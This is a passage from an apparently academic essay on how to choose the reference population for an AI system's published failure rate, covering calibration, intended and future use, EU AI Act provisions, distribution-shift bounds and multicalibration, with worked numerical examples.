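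It is a weaker answer to the epistemological problem. The airline knows which sets it cares about, but it doesn't know which methods will be calibrated on them next year. Höltgen supports inferring future calibration from past calibration with another result about finite populations. If a method's predictions are off by 0.2 on average over a whole population, at most about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 would show an average error below 0.05. A good record on 500 cases is therefore strong evidence about the population from which they are a random sample. The airline still needs to know whether next year's cases belong to that population. Höltgen accepts that the inference requires a reason to think the sample is unbiased, and that nobody can be certain of future calibration.

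Two methods can also both have excellent records and still disagree about the image of an illuminated sign that a pilot is approaching at dusk. For this image alone, a calibrated prediction would have to be exactly 0 or 1, and correct. Höltgen suggests evaluating policies instead of single decisions. A policy of taxiing slowly at dusk, for example, can have a good record over many approaches even if nobody can say what the detector will do at the next sign. This advice is sensible, but the pilot must still decide which approaches to count when judging the policy.

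### Rare and grave failures

Calibration is least helpful when failures are rare and very harmful. Suppose a small airport makes 2,000 approaches a year with a braking system that, according to its supplier, fails once in 10,000 approaches. The predictions for the year add up to 0.2 failures. The actual number is a whole number, so the predicted total will be 0.2 too high if there are no failures and at least 0.8 too low if there are any, which is a serious error when a failure means a collision.

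A year without failures wouldn't reveal much either. Assuming approaches are independent, the airport has an 82% chance of such a year if the supplier is right and a 14% chance if the system fails ten times as often as the supplier claims.

Höltgen acknowledges that when people make only a few decisions with very high stakes, calibration on so small a set is too much to assume, and that it may be wise to be more averse to risk. He suggests modelling this with interval predictions, which are calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of their lower ends and the sum of their upper ends. To allow for even one failure in 2,000 approaches, the airport would need an upper end of at least 0.05%, five times the supplier's rate. Allowing for three failures would take 0.15%. The calibration criterion doesn't determine how many failures the airport should allow for, and an interval from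 0 to 100% always satisfies it.

Pooling can help an organisation that oversees many airports. Höltgen shows that if several methods are each calibrated on their own events, their predictions are also calibrated on all the events together. A regulator that oversees 1,000 such airports could therefore compare the 200 failures expected from the supplier's rate with the number that occur. Höltgen quotes the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who argued in 1878 that reasoning from probabilities when there are few trials requires us to care about the whole community, not only our own fate. A regulator already has that duty, unlike the manager of a small airport, who is responsible for one set of runways.

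Even the regulator's total can fail to reveal much higher failure rates at a few airports. If the system failed ten times as often as claimed at 10 of the 1,000 airports, the expected total would rise only from 200 to 218, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. To find those airports, the regulator would have to examine smaller groups, with fewer failures in each. If a failure is so grave that it could happen only once anywhere, the regulator has no other deployments to pool.

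## Training data, uniform sampling, intended use and future use as candidates

Even if a system has no single true failure probability, a supplier who must publish one figure has to choose a population for it. The main candidates are the population the training data came from, all possible inputs weighted equally, the use the supplier intends, and the use people will make of the system after release.

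### The population behind the training data

Developers usually gather one large collection of examples, set some aside at random, train on the rest and test on the examples they set aside. Because the choice is random, the held-out examples differ from the training examples only by chance, and the failure rate on them is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the population that the collection represents. When training ends, this may be the only population from which the developer has a random sample.

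The choice also fits the way these systems learn. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) argue in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that, without further precautions, more examples can measurably improve a system only if the training data match the conditions in which it will operate. A developer who trained a detector on desert images therefore has good grounds for estimating its failure probability on desert images, but hardly any for estimating it in fog.

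The people who collected the data decided what the population was, often without meaning to. Suppose the bank's staff set out to label 10,000 documents for Reader A and throw out 100 that they can't read. A held-out test on documents from the remaining 9,900 gives a failure rate of 0.18%. If A misreads all 100 discarded documents, which the bank could check by phoning the senders, its failure rate on the mail as it arrived is 1.18%. The held-out test was valid, but only for documents the staff can read.

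How a developer divides the collection affects what the test measures. Suppose she has twelve images from each of 1,000 approaches to airport signs. If she sets aside individual images at random for testing, nearly every test image will have similar images from the same approach in the training set, so the test measures how the detector does on new images from approaches it was trained on. To measure how it does on new approaches, she needs to set aside all the images from some approaches.

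Attempts to improve a system can also change the population on which its failure rate is measured. Kaindl and Kramer propose that developers keep adding training data, including edge cases, until a calculated bound on the error is low enough, and they warn that the training and test distributions may then no longer match. Suppose the desert team has 10,000 images, 5% of them poor, and a detector that misses the sign in 2% of clear images and 20% of poor ones. The team adds 4,000 poor images and retrains the detector, which halves its miss rate on poor images to 10%. Poor images now make up 32% of the collection, so a random held-out test gives a miss rate of 4.6%, compared with 2.9% for the old detector on the old collection. At the desert airport, where 5% of images are still poor, the new detector would miss 2.4%.

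Training data can also supply the weights in measures that don't look like failure rates, such as robustness. Engineers measure a classifier's robustness by testing whether small changes to an input alter its answer. Dong and colleagues explain that common measures of a whole network's robustness average the results of these tests over regions around the training examples. If 5% of those examples show fog, fog gets 5% of the weight, however common it is where the network will operate. Their method instead weights the regions by the operational profile.

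The gap between training data and intended use is clearest in language models. Developers train them largely on existing documents, but users send them requests. A random sample of held-out documents is a good test of how well a model predicts documents, but it doesn't represent the requests users will send, and it contains no model replies for a judge to mark as failures.

A defender of this candidate can answer that careful collection removes these faults, and Kaindl and Kramer insist that the training data correspond to the intended domain of operation. But the test then deserves trust because the data match the use, and the use is the population that matters. If the two differed, nobody interested in the system's failures would choose the training data as the reference class.

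A better defence is to restrict the system to the population it was trained for. Kaindl and Kramer borrow the term "applicability domain" from chemical risk assessment. A classifier's error rates must stay below set thresholds inside the domain, and it can decline to answer outside it. If Reader A declined every handwritten form, its failure rate on the documents it accepted would be 0.1% at both the bank and the clinic. The clinic's staff would then have to type up half of their mail, so the clinic would still want to know what share of its mail A declines. The defence also requires a filter that recognises unfamiliar inputs, and the mix of inputs inside the domain can still vary.

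### Every input equally likely

Uniform sampling gives every possible input the same weight. It doesn't require predicting what users will do, and a supplier can't lower the estimated failure probability by testing mainly on easy cases. It is also supported by the principle of indifference, an old philosophical rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Equal weights are correct for a device that checks randomly generated lottery numbers.

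For most inputs, though, "equally likely" depends on how somebody describes them. Take a detector that misses every sign when visibility is below 200 metres and none when it is higher, and let visibility range from 100 to 1,000 metres. A tester who treats all distances in the range as equally likely calculates a miss rate of 11%, because the bad stretch covers 100 of the 900 metres. Her colleague describes the same weather by the density of the fog, which is roughly inversely proportional to visibility. If all densities are equally likely, the miss rate is

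(1/100 − 1/200) / (1/100 − 1/1,000) = 56%

A third tester, who gives every doubling of visibility the same weight, gets 30%. All three have treated the possibilities equally, each on a different scale, and nothing about the detector or the fog favours one scale over the others.

When inputs are grouped into categories with equal weights, the average failure rate depends on how the tester divides them. With two categories, printed letters and handwritten forms, Reader A's average is 4.05%. If the tester splits handwriting into block capitals, where A fails on 2%, and joined-up writing, where it fails on 14%, the average over the three categories is 5.4%. If the tester instead leaves handwriting whole and splits the letters into invoices, statements and notices, each with a failure rate of 0.1%, the average over the four categories is 2.1%.

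One option is to give every possible array of pixels the same weight, since pixels are the most basic description of an image, but almost all such arrays look like television static. Even in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each black or white at random, the chance that at least 90% of them match a given picture of a sign is below one in 10⁶³. A tester who drew arrays this way would never see a sign, so she could not measure how often the detector misses one. She would also find that a detector that never reports a sign makes practically no errors. Random strings of characters would be an equally poor test of a chatbot.

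Nobody proposes testing a braking system on static, but equal weights enter real safety arguments less conspicuously. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from a strict requirement. Let A(i) mean that input i meets the assumptions about where and how the system operates, and let G(i) mean that the system's output for i meets its safety guarantees. Ideally, G(i) would hold for every input that satisfies A(i). Burton accepts that nobody can prove this for a realistic system, so he replaces it with a probability. If P(i) is how often input i occurs in the operating domain, the system is acceptably safe when

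[Σ P(i) over inputs with A(i) and G(i)] / [Σ P(i) over inputs with A(i)] ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the system meets its guarantees. One minus the left-hand side is the failure probability p(f, D), with D as the distribution of inputs that meet the assumptions.

Burton then points out that engineers can never know P perfectly for something as complex as automated driving. As a proxy he uses a measured failure rate:

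λ = (number of inputs with A(i) but not G(i)) / (number of inputs with A(i))

λ does not account for how often each input occurs. Burton uses λ in place of the probability of failure, on the stated assumption that "all inputs in the domain may occur with equal probability". Suppose the desert team tests its detector on 1,000 clear images and 1,000 poor ones, and the detector misses 20 in the first group and 200 in the second. Then λ is 11%, and the detector appears to break Pai's limit of 10%. If the two groups are weighted by their actual frequencies at the desert airport, the miss rate is 2.9%.

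Burton's remedy is to choose test inputs that reflect the expected distribution in the operating domain. Weighting the inputs equally then does no harm, because the sample already reflects how often each kind of input occurs. But Burton also describes the measured inputs as "unique samples", and a tester who takes this to mean that repeated inputs count once will change the weights. For example, a chatbot's log might contain 10,000 requests, of which 5,001 are the same greeting and 4,999 are all different. If the chatbot handles the greeting correctly and fails on 500 of the others, the measured failure rate is 5% with the duplicates included and 10% without them.

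Testing each group an equal number of times is still sensible because it measures every group's failure rate with the same precision. If the tester reports each rate separately, others can combine them with whatever weights they need. Tests that vary visibility or lighting in even steps also help engineers find where a system begins to fail. However, the unweighted average of the results does not describe the failure rate that any user experiences.

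### The use that a provider intends

A provider can also define the reference class by stating the system's intended use. Customers can learn from the statement what the provider has tested, and a court or regulator can use it to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. It is available before the system has any customers, so a tester can work from it without waiting for records of use. People already judge failures of ordinary products by intended use. If a ladder breaks under twice its rated load, its maker can reasonably say that the break doesn't count against the ladder.

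The intended use of an automated vehicle is usually stated as an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle should be able to drive itself. It might cover dual carriageways in daylight, at up to 110 kilometres an hour, in dry weather or rain. The international standard ISO 21448 deals with road vehicles whose functions prove inadequate even though nothing has broken. It requires manufacturers to set quantitative acceptance criteria. According to Burton, it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended functions, so manufacturers must also consider drivers who don't follow the manual.

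A list of permitted conditions doesn't determine the failure rate, because it doesn't include how often each condition occurs. Suppose a vehicle has one crash per million kilometres on dry roads and ten in rain. A fleet that drives 2% of its distance in rain has 1.2 crashes per million kilometres, and one that drives 30% in rain has 3.7, though both stay within the declared domain. Many manufacturers' domains could include both a Californian highway and an old Italian city. Kaindl and Kramer suggest separate distributions for these two settings, with an extra layer of software that recognises the context and selects the right one.

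Adding how often inputs occur to the statement would specify a complete test distribution. Pai treats a careful description of these frequencies as a key requirement when engineers define a learned model's operating domain, and Zhao likewise asks for probabilities within a vehicle's domain, not just a list of scenarios. The frequencies are forecasts, since a provider can't decide how often it will rain on a customer's roads. Customers will judge them by how well they match actual driving.

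In the European Union, the provider's statement also has legal force. Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act of 2024 defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, an unofficial annotated copy, includes this definition.

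The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, refer back to this purpose. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose and to have appropriate statistical properties. Article 10(4) adds that the data must take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the purpose requires. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and come with instructions that declare their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires those instructions to describe the intended purpose, the accuracy that users can expect, and known and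 foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The definitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products and safety components covered by the product laws in Annex I.

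Suppose a provider sells software whose stated purpose is to sort applications for office jobs in Ireland. It misjudges 2% of applications on a standard form and 10% of those in free form. One Irish employer receives 10% of applications in free form and another receives 70%, so the failure rate is 2.8% for the first and 7.6% for the second. The stated purpose covers both employers. The words "sufficiently representative" rule out a test set with no free-form applications, but they don't specify which employer's mix it should represent. Article 10 also allows a combination of data sets to meet its standards, so on a literal reading the test set could have a different mix from the collection as a whole. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make the weight given to each kind of application explicit.

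A provider can also lower the published failure rate without improving the system, by describing the intended use more narrowly. If the software is declared to be only for standard forms, its published rate drops to 2%, but an employer who uses it on a mix containing 30% free-form applications will still see 4.4%. In Burton's formula, the provider has tightened A(i), which removes difficult inputs from both the failures and the total. Burton expects that engineers will often have to restrict the scenarios in which the system operates to make a convincing safety argument. Such a restriction is a good safety measure, but only if the system then stays out of the excluded scenarios.

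Manufacturers are most tempted to narrow a system's intended domain after failures have occurred. Suppose a fleet has ten crashes in a million kilometres, seven of them in heavy rain, which makes up 5% of the distance. If the manufacturer then declares that heavy rain was never part of the domain, that leaves three crashes in 950,000 kilometres. The crash rate falls from 10 to 3.2 per million kilometres only because the seven crashes in heavy rain are no longer counted.

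Providers of general-purpose models have a related incentive to restrict intended use. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that some were already forbidding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to limit their exposure to regulation. It also says that the notion of intended purpose "sits oddly" with such systems. If a company offers one assistant for every task on a computer, its stated purpose barely narrows the reference class, except by excluding the uses it forbids.

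The law has some defences against this. The definition of intended purpose includes sales materials and statements, so a provider who advertises software as able to read any CV can't easily use the manual to limit its intended purpose to standard forms. The 2026 regulation goes further for intimate images of people produced without their consent. From 2 December 2026, it will ban systems made to produce such images, as well as systems for which they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. To apply the second test, a regulator has to consider what people will do with the system, whatever the provider intended.

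### The use that is still to come

If somebody wants a failure probability in order to prevent harm, future use is the strongest of the four candidates, because the inputs that can cause the harm are those the system will receive after the decision. Training data can still be useful if later inputs resemble them, and a statement of intended use can help if people follow it.

Zhao reaches the same view from the engineering definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in a fixed program causes a failure whenever the triggering input and state occur, and some users trigger the fault far more often than others. Zhao concludes that assessors should state a language model's reliability for specified users and conditions of use, even though language models make every step of the assessment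 harder.

Zhao gives the example of a customer-support service built on a language model. It reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers questions about bills and can recommend passing a case to staff, but it can't change an account. One unit of use is a conversation about a disputed bill, which ends when the service gives an answer or a referral, the customer gives up or the conversation reaches a length limit. Serious failures include materially wrong advice, disclosing private account information and falsely reporting that the dispute is resolved. The company accepts a version only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure, for a stated population of customers, is below 2.5%.

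Zhao then supposes that the estimate is 1.8% and the upper bound 2.9%. The estimate is within the limit, but the evidence doesn't support acceptance. Nor does it prove that the true rate is too high. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. With the same share of failures, the company would need about 1,450 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%. Zhao stresses that all the numbers are hypothetical. The example is useful because it specifies the population, unit and standard of evidence for the figure, and restricts acceptance to a stated period and stated limits on change.

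The most basic objection to future use as a candidate is that nobody can sample it, so developers have to argue that their test conversations resemble future ones. Zhao notes that important groups of tasks may be sparse in company records, that privacy rules limit what assessors can see, and that user feedback is selective. Zhao responds by treating the operational profile as a forecast and checking whether it helps predict later failures. People similarly prefer weather forecasts that have done well, even though forecasters can't sample the future either.

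### Whose future use?

Naming the users does not fully determine the weights. Suppose that, of every 100 customers of the support service, 90 have one billing dispute a year and ten have 20 each. The service fails in 5% of the occasional users' conversations and 1% of the frequent users', perhaps because the frequent users have learned how to phrase a complaint. In a year these 100 people have 290 conversations, of which about 2.2% fail. But if the company gives each customer the same weight, the average failure rate is 4.6%. The service therefore meets the 2.5% limit only if conversations are weighted equally. Zhao's criterion refers to conversations, which suits a company that wants to count incidents, but an advocate for customers could reasonably prefer to weight customers equally.

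Either average can also hide a group that experiences most of the failures. If the service always failed for one customer in fifty, perhaps those whose bills are in an unusual format, and never for anyone else, its overall failure rate would be 2%. The company would accept the service if the test were large enough. More people would use a service that was useless to 2% of customers than one that was slightly unreliable for everyone, but a regulator might well forbid only the first.

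The usual response is to add requirements for particular groups, but these protect only the groups that somebody has thought of. Burton's examples of safety requirements include distributing errors equally across classes of input and capping the number of consecutive errors. Article 10 requires providers to consider, where applicable, the people on whom they intend a high-risk system to be used, and to examine their data for biases that could cause harm or lead to discrimination.

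The way a system is used also changes after release. Suppose the service fails in 1% of straightforward disputes and 6% of contested ones, where the customer and the company disagree about the facts. With 16% of disputes contested, the overall failure rate is 1.8%. If the company then raises prices and the contested share grows to 40%, the rate becomes 3.0%, although the software is the same. Zhao separates changes to the service, changes in its use and changes in how assessors judge failure, since each can invalidate a different part of the evidence. The record of an assessment should therefore include a review date and list the changes that require an earlier review.

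European law covers such changes less fully for older products. Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk system already on the market when the new requirements start to apply generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A new mix of customers isn't in itself a design change, so it could double an older system's failure rate without bringing the system under the requirements.

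Use can also change in response to the system, as it did at the coastal airport once controllers knew that the detector did badly in fog. The failure probability then becomes

p = Σₓ D_f(x) · r(x)

where D_f is the distribution of inputs that people produce once they have system f and know something about it. Imagine that the support company publishes its failure rate, q percent, and that customers bring more contested disputes the lower this figure is, so that the contested share is 0.5 − 0.1q. The failure rate in use, in percent, is then

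1 + 5 · (0.5 − 0.1q) = 3.5 − 0.5q

If the company publishes the 1.8% from its test, the contested share rises to 32% and the failure rate rises to 2.6%, which is over the limit. In this example, the only published figure that will come true is about 2.3%, the solution of q = 3.5 − 0.5q. To find it, the company would need to know how customers respond to published figures, which it cannot learn from testing the software.

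A failure rate can also fall because the users who experience the most failures leave. Suppose a service has 1,000 users who each ask one question a month. It fails on 30% of the questions from 100 of them and 1% of the questions from the other 900, so its overall failure rate is 3.9%. If the 100 leave, the rate drops to 1%. A company that tracked only this rate would see a large improvement while losing the customers it served worst.

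Article 10 requires providers to look for biases in their data, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Article 15 has a rule on such feedback loops, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. That rule doesn't cover the support service, which doesn't learn, even though its users adapt to it.

Deliberate attack is the extreme form of adaptation. Zhao warns that attackers can choose their inputs in response to a system's defences, so their behaviour need not follow any distribution estimated from ordinary use. If a particular wording makes the service disclose private account details, and customers happen to use it once in a million conversations, the failure hardly affects the average. But an attacker who discovers the wording can send it a thousand times in an afternoon. Zhao leaves such risks to a separate security argument based on worst cases, thereby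 conceding that frequency in expected use is the wrong measure for them.

These difficulties make future use hard to estimate, but they don't strengthen the case for the other candidates. A price rise or an attacker can also make a held-out sample of old conversations unrepresentative, and customers may bring harder disputes whatever purpose the provider states. Zhao suggests that developers who can't justify a single forecast work with a set of plausible profiles. If the data are too thin even for that, Zhao suggests admitting that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

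### One service and several decisions

"Future use" still includes many populations, and which one matters depends on the decision. Suppose human clerks could handle the disputes instead of the support service, and that they fail in 2% of straightforward disputes and 4% of contested ones. The company must decide whether to release the service. An insurer offers companies that use the service insurance against serious failures, and most buyers have many contested disputes. A customer with a contested bill must choose between using the service and phoning a clerk.

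| Decision | Disputes that matter | Service fails | Clerks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release | All the company's disputes, 16% contested | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| What to charge for cover | Policyholders' disputes, 40% contested | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Whether to rely on it | One customer's contested dispute | 6% | 4% |

The service does fail less often than the company's clerks, as the company says, but the customer is still right to telephone. If the insurer pays 100 euros per failure and sets its premium from the company's 1.8% failure rate, it collects 1.80 euros per conversation and pays out 3.00 on average. None of the three is mistaken about the software. The company could lower its failure rate to about 1.5% by sending contested disputes to clerks and leaving the rest to the service, but it would discover this only by looking at the two kinds of dispute separately.

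Although the right reference class depends on the decision, an insurer deciding for itself has little freedom to choose a convenient one. Averaging over other people's disputes doesn't make its own policyholders' disputes any easier, and the insurer loses money if it acts as though it did. A supplier that publishes a failure rate for others to act on has more freedom, because it doesn't bear the losses when the rate misleads them. It therefore matters whether people who rely on a published rate can tell which population it describes, and whether that population resembles their own.

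The purpose of the customer's decision determines whose outcome counts, but not which past conversations are the best evidence about that outcome. The 6% is an average over contested disputes of every sort, while her dispute is about charges for using a phone abroad.

Suppliers can help by publishing the 1% and 6% failure rates alongside the 1.8%. The company, the insurer and the customer can then each weight the two rates by their own mix of disputes, and the results will be right as long as the failure rate within each kind of dispute stays the same.

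## Guarantees that hold over many reference classes

A supplier who can't predict how customers will use a system can publish an upper limit on its failure rate for a set of test distributions. The limit holds for every customer whose inputs follow one of those distributions, even if the supplier never learns which one. It must be at least as high as the failure rate on the worst distribution in the set, so covering more customers usually raises the limit.

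### Distributions close to the tested one

A guarantee can cover every distribution within some distance of the test distribution D. Suppose a system's failure probability under D is 0.01%, and let Q be the distribution of its inputs in use. The guaranteed upper limit on the failure probability under Q depends heavily on how the engineer measures distance.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and D give to the same set of inputs. It equals the total weight that has to move from some inputs to others to turn D into Q. The failure probability changes by

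p(f, Q) − p(f, D) = Σₓ [Q(x) − D(x)] · r(x)

Only inputs more frequent under Q can raise this sum, and r(x) is never above 1, so the increase is at most the total weight those inputs gain, which is the total variation distance. If the distance is at most 0.01, the failure probability in use is at most 0.01% + 1% = 1.01%.

An engineer can instead limit the factor by which any single input becomes more frequent. If Q(x) ≤ K · D(x) for every input x, then

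p(f, Q) = Σₓ Q(x) · r(x) ≤ K · Σₓ D(x) · r(x) = K · p(f, D)

When no input is more than ten times as frequent in use as in the test, the failure probability is at most 0.1%.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of these factors over the inputs in use:

KL(Q‖D) = Σₓ Q(x) · ln[Q(x)/D(x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Sorting the outcomes into failures and successes can't increase the divergence, so if p and q are the failure probabilities under D and Q,

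q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(Q‖D)

If p is 0.01% and the divergence is at most 0.01, q can be at most about 0.38%. Under the worst Q, failures are about 38 times as frequent and little else changes.

If Q contains entirely new inputs, the frequency ratio and the Kullback-Leibler divergence are infinite, so limits based on those measures don't apply. A total variation distance of 0.01 allows up to 1% of Q's inputs to be new, and the limit of 1.01% holds even if the system fails on all of them.

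All these upper limits can be far above the failure rate that customers see, because they allow for changes that make exactly the inputs on which the system fails more common. The table uses the desert airport's 2.9% miss rate to calculate upper limits on the rate at the coastal airport, where 50% of images are poor, compared with 5% at the desert airport. The calculation assumes that images taken in the same kind of weather are alike at both airports.

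| Measure of distance | Limit for a failure rate of 0.01% | Distance from desert to coast | Limit for the coastal airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.01% at a distance of 0.01 | 0.45 | 47.9% |
| Frequency ratio | 0.1% at a ratio of 10 | 10 | 29% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.38% at a divergence of 0.01 | 0.83 | 42% |

The detector actually misses 11% of the signs there.

An engineer can also work backwards to find how much change a system can tolerate. The billing service fails in 1.8% of conversations and has a limit of 2.5%, so the total variation bound guarantees compliance only up to a distance of 0.007. But if the only change is a larger share of contested disputes, the service stays within its limit until that share rises from 16% to 30%, which is a distance of 0.14, or twenty times as far.

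The distance between two distributions is also hard to measure. Most long prompts to a chatbot occur only once, so two samples of long prompts would share few prompts even if they came from the same users. The engineer can sort prompts into groups and compare the size of each group across the two samples, but this misses any change within the groups and may underestimate the distance.

### The worst group and the likely mixes

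A supplier who knows nothing about a customer's mix of inputs can publish the failure rate of the worst group, because no mix of the groups can have a higher one. The detector misses 20% of signs in poor images and 2% in clear ones, so its miss rate will be at most 20% at any airport with the same kinds of clear and poor images. This limit is tighter than the 29% in the table because it uses the separate results for each kind of weather.

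The worst group's rate limits nothing outside the groups. Let M be the highest group rate and u the share of inputs that belong to no tested group. The system might fail on all of those, so the overall limit becomes

(1 − u) · M + u

At an airport where 5% of the images show snow, which nobody tested, the limit is 0.95 × 20% + 5% = 24%. The limit can also be wrong if the inputs within a group change, for example at an airport where poor weather always means dense fog.

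Tests of many small groups also tend to exaggerate the worst group's failure rate. Suppose a system fails on 1% of inputs in each of 100 groups, and a tester tries 300 inputs per group. The highest measured rate will typically be around 2.7%, although no group is worse than another.

Suppliers usually know something about the mix of cases their system will face, and they can use it to lower the limit on the failure rate. Zhao suggests using sets or intervals of plausible operational profiles where precise frequencies are hard to defend. Suppose the billing service fails in 1% of straightforward disputes, 6% of contested ones and 12% of those in a language it handles badly. The company expects straightforward disputes to make up 55% to 85% of conversations, contested ones 10% to 40%, and those in the difficult language 2% to 10%. To find the worst profile, an analyst gives each kind its lowest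 permitted share, then assigns the remaining 33% to the kinds with the highest failure rates first. Disputes in the difficult language reach 10% and contested ones reach 35%, which gives a failure rate of 3.85%. Assigning the remainder in the opposite order gives the lowest rate, 1.87%. The company can therefore promise a rate of at most 3.85%, compared with 12% if it allowed every mix.

If the plausible profiles differ greatly, the interval may be too wide to be useful. For GPT-4o, it already runs from 12.7% to 41.2% across the three assumed mixes of reading questions. Zhao suggests a similar calculation for wording, in which the assessor takes the lowest chance of success over a justified set of ways users might phrase a request.

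### Averaging a failure predictor over new inputs

A single limit is cautious for most customers. A supplier can give each customer a more precise estimate by publishing a failure predictor g, which estimates the chance g(x) that the system fails on input x. The customer applies it to a sample of their own inputs and takes the average:

estimated failure rate = [g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)] / n

The customer doesn't have to judge any outputs, or even run the system. But a predictor that is right on average for the supplier's test data can be badly wrong on a different mix of cases, so it has to be right on the groups that make up that mix.

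Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It is the property that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies within every group in a large, stated collection. They were concerned that algorithms' predictions about people might be discriminatory. Kim, Kern and colleagues later showed in *Universal adaptability* (2022) that multicalibration also helps with estimates for new populations.

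To apply their definition to failures, let Y be 1 if the system fails on an input X and 0 if it succeeds. Let C be a collection of functions c(x), such as one that equals 1 for handwritten forms and 0 for other documents. The predictor is multicalibrated with error α if, for every c in C,

|E_D[c(X) · (Y − g(X))]| ≤ α

where E_D is the average over the test distribution. Kim and colleagues note that this is the weaker of two versions, often called multiaccuracy. The stronger version also compares predictions with outcomes at each level of predicted risk, so that if the predictor gives 5% to a thousand foggy images, the detector should miss about fifty of them.

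The α in this definition is an error averaged over all inputs, so the error within a small group can be much larger. If a group makes up 1% of the inputs and α is 0.1 percentage points, the average prediction within the group can be wrong by 10 percentage points.

To build such a predictor, the developer starts with any predictor and a set of test results. The developer then audits the predictor by searching C for a function for which the predictor violates the definition, for example by fitting a regression to the remaining errors. If the audit finds one, the developer adjusts the predictions for the affected inputs and repeats the audit, until no function in C shows an error above α.

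This process must end, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the outcomes. Suppose a group contains a share μ of the inputs, and the system fails there more often than predicted by an average of ε. Adding ε to each prediction in the group changes the mean squared error within it by

−2ε · ε + ε² = −ε²

and the mean squared error over all inputs therefore falls by με². The same holds if the predictions are too high and the developer subtracts ε. Since the squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below zero, there can be at most 1/(με²) corrections of this size.

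Multicalibration on two groups doesn't guarantee correct predictions where the groups overlap. In an extreme case, half of the signs at an airport are illuminated, half of the approaches are at dusk, and the two are unrelated. The detector misses 20% of illuminated signs at dusk and 20% of ordinary signs by day, and no others. A predictor that gives every image 10% is right on average for illuminated signs, ordinary signs, dusk and day, but the risk of missing an illuminated sign at dusk is twice that. The audit would find this error only if C included the overlap.

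### Why the average transfers

Let w(x) = Q(x)/D(x) be the factor by which input x is more frequent for the customer than in the test. The true failure probability under Q minus the average prediction is

E_Q[Y − g(X)] = E_D[w(X) · (Y − g(X))]

If C contains w, multicalibration keeps this difference within α. If C contains only an approximation c, the error is at most α + E_D|w(X) − c(X)|, because Y − g(X) lies between −1 and 1. This bound is the core of Kim and colleagues' theorem. They call a predictor universally adaptable if, on every new population, it does nearly as well as reweighting the original results for that population.

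The clinic and the bank can therefore use the same predictor. If it predicts a failure rate of 0.1% for letters and 8% for forms, the bank calculates a rate of 0.18% for Reader A and the clinic calculates 4.05%, without either sending its mail to the developer. But because forms are 50 times as frequent at the clinic as in the bank's mail, an error limit of 0.01 percentage points on each group could become an error of about 0.5 points at the clinic if C contains only these two groups. The developer needs many test results on forms to rule this out, just as with ordinary reweighting.

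The theorem assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same when the population changes. A fixed system with a fixed judge easily satisfies this assumption, as long as x records everything that affects the output. The assumption becomes doubtful if the predictor receives only a summary such as "handwritten form", which doesn't distinguish block capitals from joined-up writing.

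Kim and colleagues tested the method by training a mortality predictor on one US health survey and using it to estimate the 15-year death rate in another, which sampled people differently. The death rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, so using the first rate as the estimate for the second would give an error of 10.1 percentage points. Reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points. The predictor's error was 1.1 points before multicalibration and 0.5 points after.

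The multicalibrated predictor did less well for people aged 18 to 24, who rarely died. It put their death rate at about 4.0%, when the actual rate was 2.2%. Two forms of reweighting were off by at most 0.4 points. An error of 1.8 points hardly matters when the rate is 50%, but it would make the predictor useless for a system that fails once in 10,000 uses.

Another experiment shows how much the errors depend on C. The researchers used online interviews to estimate how many people voted in the 2014 US midterm election, and tested the estimates under increasingly extreme artificial changes in the population. A predictor audited with decision trees had small errors when the change followed a decision tree, but considerable errors when it followed a logistic formula. A predictor audited with a form of linear regression had low errors overall.

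### Groups that nobody has named

With language models, it is often unclear which groups to put in C. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) estimates the probability that a model's answer is correct. It forms groups by clustering the embeddings of prompts and answers, and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Subtracting the confidence score from one gives a predicted probability of failure, but if the score depends on the model's answer, the customer must obtain that answer first.

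Representations can protect some groups that nobody has specified. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Such a judge may favour longer answers or answers from its own family of models. The paper proves that multicalibration limits such biases, even unnamed ones, if the representation captures the pattern of the judge's errors. The representation needn't identify the members of the group.

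Otherwise the error can be large. In one construction from the paper, a judge that gives every comparison 50% is perfectly calibrated overall but can be wrong by as much as 50 percentage points within a group. Specifying the group in the calibration procedure removes the part of the error that comes from the representation. The remaining error can still be large for a small group, because the bound divides by the group's share of the cases.

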